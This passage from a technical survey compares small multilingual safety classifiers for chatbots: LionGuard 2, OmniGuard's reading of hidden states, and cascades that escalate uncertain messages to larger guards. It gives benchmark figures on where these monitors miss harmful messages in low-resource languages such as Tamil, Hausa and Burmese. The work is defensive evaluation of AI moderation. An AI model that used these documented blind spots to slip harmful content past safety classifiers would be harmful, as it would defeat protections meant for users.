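The network has one output for whether a message is safe or unsafe, and others for six categories of harm. Some categories have two levels of severity. In the hate category, for example, the network estimates the probability that a message is at least discriminatory and the probability that it is hate speech. The second probability can never exceed the first, because hate speech also counts as discriminatory.

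Training took about a minute on an ordinary processor and used 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. Tan and colleagues had six people and six language models label a sample, then used the three models that agreed best with the people to label the rest. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, public English datasets alone gave 45.3, and the two together gave 81.5. Some of the test material came from the same kinds of forums, which favors the local comments, but the 35-point difference between local and public data is very large.

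The training data contained almost no text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, so the classifier's ability in those languages came mainly from the embeddings. When Tan and colleagues replaced OpenAI's embeddings with others and retrained the same network, the scores on the Singaporean test RabakBench changed greatly.

| Embedding model | F1, Singlish | F1, Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 88.1 | 66.6 |
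| Cohere multilingual v3 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
| Cohere v4 | 61.1 | 3.8 |
| BGE-M3 (open) | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed 2 (open) | 44.6 | 41.7 |

With one of Cohere's embedding models, the classifier caught only about 2% of the harmful messages in Tamil. The embedding model therefore limits how well this design can work in a given language.

Even the 88.1 in Singlish is only slightly better than the score of about 87 that a classifier would get by flagging everything. SGHateCheck, a hate speech test for Singapore's languages, gives a clearer comparison with larger guards. On it, LionGuard 2 scored at least 12 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 in Singlish, Chinese and Malay, but about 8 points lower in Tamil, which Tan and colleagues list as only partly supported.

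On a single processor, the embedding step handles about 250 tokens per second, so a 50-token message takes about a fifth of a second. The small network adds about 3 milliseconds and would fit on any phone, but OpenAI's embedding model runs only on a remote server. The whole system could run locally with an open embedding model, but the table suggests it would do much worse. If OpenAI changed or withdrew its model, the operator would have to retrain and retest the classifier.

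### Reading the guarded model's internal states

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that takes as input the guarded model's hidden states, which are that model's internal representation of the prompt. The guarded model has to process the prompt anyway to answer it, so the classifier reuses that processing for moderation.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces new hidden states. In some layers, an English sentence and its Hindi translation have similar hidden states, which helps safety training carry over from one language to the other. Verma and colleagues look for the most suitable layer with this score:

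U = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated sentences

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The score subtracts the similarity of unrelated sentences because some layers may represent all sentences in almost the same way. For example, a layer where translations have a similarity of 0.95 and unrelated sentences 0.93 scores only 0.02. A layer with similarities of 0.80 and 0.30 scores 0.50 and is much more useful, because its hidden states reflect what a sentence means.

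In Llama 3.3, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters, layer 57 of 81 worked best. A classifier that read this layer was right 73.4% of the time on four tests of toxic text, compared with 64.4% for layer 10, 68.3% for layer 75 and 59.1% for the last layer.

Verma and colleagues translated 2,800 English examples into 52 other languages and 20 ciphers, such as one that shifts each letter of the alphabet. They trained their classifier, OmniGuard, on about half of these languages and ciphers. The table gives its accuracy and that of three other guards.

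| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard, reading Llama 3.3 | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 94.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 82.2% | 75.8% |
| DuoGuard, 1 billion | 71.4% | 46.3% |

OmniGuard has by far the smallest gap, at less than 3 points. But nine of the 13 tests seem to contain only harmful prompts, since another classifier that flagged almost nothing scored close to 0% on them. On the other four, which also include harmless text, PolyGuard was 1 to 3 points more accurate than OmniGuard. So OmniGuard may catch more harm in low-resource languages partly because it flags more text overall, harmful or not.

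OmniGuard's accuracy in a language tends to rise with Llama's ability to tell positive from negative sentences in that language. So the guarded model's language skill limits the classifier's. This is less dangerous than the mismatch described earlier, where only the guarded model can interpret a harmful request. But a classifier can still fail to use the guarded model's language skill. The simple probe that Oppong and colleagues trained only on English prompts often failed in Hausa and Twi.

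OmniGuard adds very little processing time per message. On a set of 520 harmful prompts, it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 for DuoGuard and 410 for PolyGuard. These times exclude Llama's own computation, which is needed anyway if the model is going to answer. However, Llama has to run through 57 layers before OmniGuard can block a prompt, whereas a separate input classifier would stop the prompt before it reached Llama.

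A 70-billion-parameter model won't fit on a phone. A developer could train the same kind of classifier on a chatbot small enough to run there, but the classifier would have only the smaller model's language skills. The design also requires access to the guarded model's hidden states. A company can get these from its own model or an open one, but not from a closed model it uses through another company's service.

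### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

In a cascade, the small classifier decides the cases it is confident about and escalates the others to a larger model. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives a common rule, which is to escalate a message if its score is within a margin δ of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.3, the small classifier would pass messages that score below 0.2, block those above 0.8 and escalate the rest. Widening the margin reduces misses but sends more messages to the larger model.

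The cascade misses two groups of harmful messages:

miss rate = share below the margin + share escalated × the larger model's miss rate on them

The following hypothetical example has 1,000 harmful messages in English and 1,000 in Hausa. The larger model misses 10% of the escalated messages in English and 20% in Hausa.

| Harmful messages | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.2, passed | 20 | 300 |
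| Score from 0.2 to 0.8, escalated | 180 | 250 |
| Score above 0.8, blocked | 800 | 450 |
| Escalated but missed by the larger model | 18 | 50 |
| Total missed | 38 | 350 |

Suppose the small classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.5, would have missed 100 of these messages in English and 400 in Hausa. Escalation cuts the misses by 62% in English, to 38, but by only 12.5% in Hausa, to 350. Hausa therefore goes from four times as many misses as English to about nine times as many. Even a perfect larger model would leave 300 misses in Hausa, because the small classifier was confidently wrong about those messages and never escalated them.

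Confident errors like these do occur in low-resource languages. In tests by Du and colleagues, the models' accuracy was an average of 3.5 points lower outside English, while their confidence was only 1.8 points lower. The gap between the two drops was widest on safety questions in Swahili, where accuracy fell by about 15 points and confidence by only about 3.

In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested cascades in which a model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters passes some questions to a model with 3 to 4 billion, in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. On reading comprehension and topic classification, escalating the half of the questions the small model was least confident about gave accuracy 1.4 to 5.6 points higher than escalating questions at random. On knowledge and reasoning questions, the small model's confidence was hardly better than chance at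 identifying errors that the larger model would correct. Accuracy on these questions was 20% to 25%, but escalating exactly the right ones would have raised it to 33% to 36%.

These were not safety tests, and detecting harmful messages may resemble either kind of task, depending on the message. A request for bomb-making instructions may be easy to recognise by its topic, but spotting a caste insult takes local knowledge. Du and colleagues found a similar difference. In Swahili, accuracy on toxic language fell by 37 points, while accuracy on topic classification hardly fell in any language.

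*Does System One Transfer?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial classification model, in regional languages of Indonesia and found that its confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy. But in these languages the model was worse at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones, so a cascade would catch fewer errors per message escalated.

A small classifier can also be too uncertain in a language, which raises the cost by sending more posts to review. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a hate speech system that sent uncertain posts to human reviewers. It sent 19.7% of clean posts but 78.6% of those in Tamil. The system worked better when it compared the classifier's verdicts on two versions of the same post and escalated the post if they disagreed. For posts that mix languages, this method sent 35.5% to review and wrongly accepted only 0.3%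 of hateful posts, but it wrongly flagged 4.6% of harmless ones. An operator would need a reliable way to produce the second version.

The timings in *GLiNER Guard* give an idea of when a cascade saves time. The paper's 147-million-parameter encoder takes 20 milliseconds per message and has an F1 of 66.2 on PolyGuard's multilingual prompts. The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard takes 51 milliseconds and scores 85.8. If the encoder escalates a share q of messages to YuFeng-XGuard, the average time is 20 + 51q milliseconds. Sending every message straight to the larger model would be faster once q exceeds 61%. At the 78.6% review rate for Tamil, the cascade would average 60 milliseconds.

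### Escalating by language

Where the small classifier is no better than guessing, its confidence doesn't help choose which messages to escalate to the larger model. The 0.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard ranks harmful and harmless prompts in Burmese almost at random, so escalating a fifth of Burmese messages would send the larger model only about a fifth of the harmful ones. It makes more sense to escalate all Burmese messages. If they make up 1% of traffic, this adds about half a millisecond to the average time per message at *GLiNER Guard*'s speeds.

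A small classifier can borrow language skill from a larger model only if the larger model is better in that language. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests using its 4-billion-parameter version to review borderline cases from the 0.8-billion one. In Hindi, however, the larger version was no better at separating harmful prompts from safe ones, so escalating Hindi cases would use more compute with little benefit.

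For languages where the small classifier works reasonably well, *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting a separate escalation threshold for each. It also advises treating a high escalation rate as a reason to collect training data. Another option is to improve how messages are selected for escalation. *SafeRoute* (2025) trains a separate model to predict when the larger guard will be right and the smaller one wrong. On most of its tests, this model identified those cases much better than the small guard's own uncertainty did. *Gatekeeper* (2025) instead trains the small model to distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. For Hausa, either method would probably need examples of the small classifier's mistakes in that language.

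*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a cascade that uses an ordinary processor and a chip specialised for neural networks, so the small and large models could both run on one machine. But a phone that can hold only the small classifier has to send uncertain messages to a server. When the phone is offline, it has to either pass or block them.

Setting rules by language also requires software that identifies the language, and *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* notes that this software is weaker in low-resource languages. If it mistakes Hausa for English, the message gets the English threshold. An operator can look for such failures by having the larger model check a random sample of the messages that the small classifier confidently passed. The sample has to be large, though. If 30 of 10,000 Hausa messages are harmful but confidently passed, a random check of 1,000 would find only about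 three, even if the larger model recognised them all.
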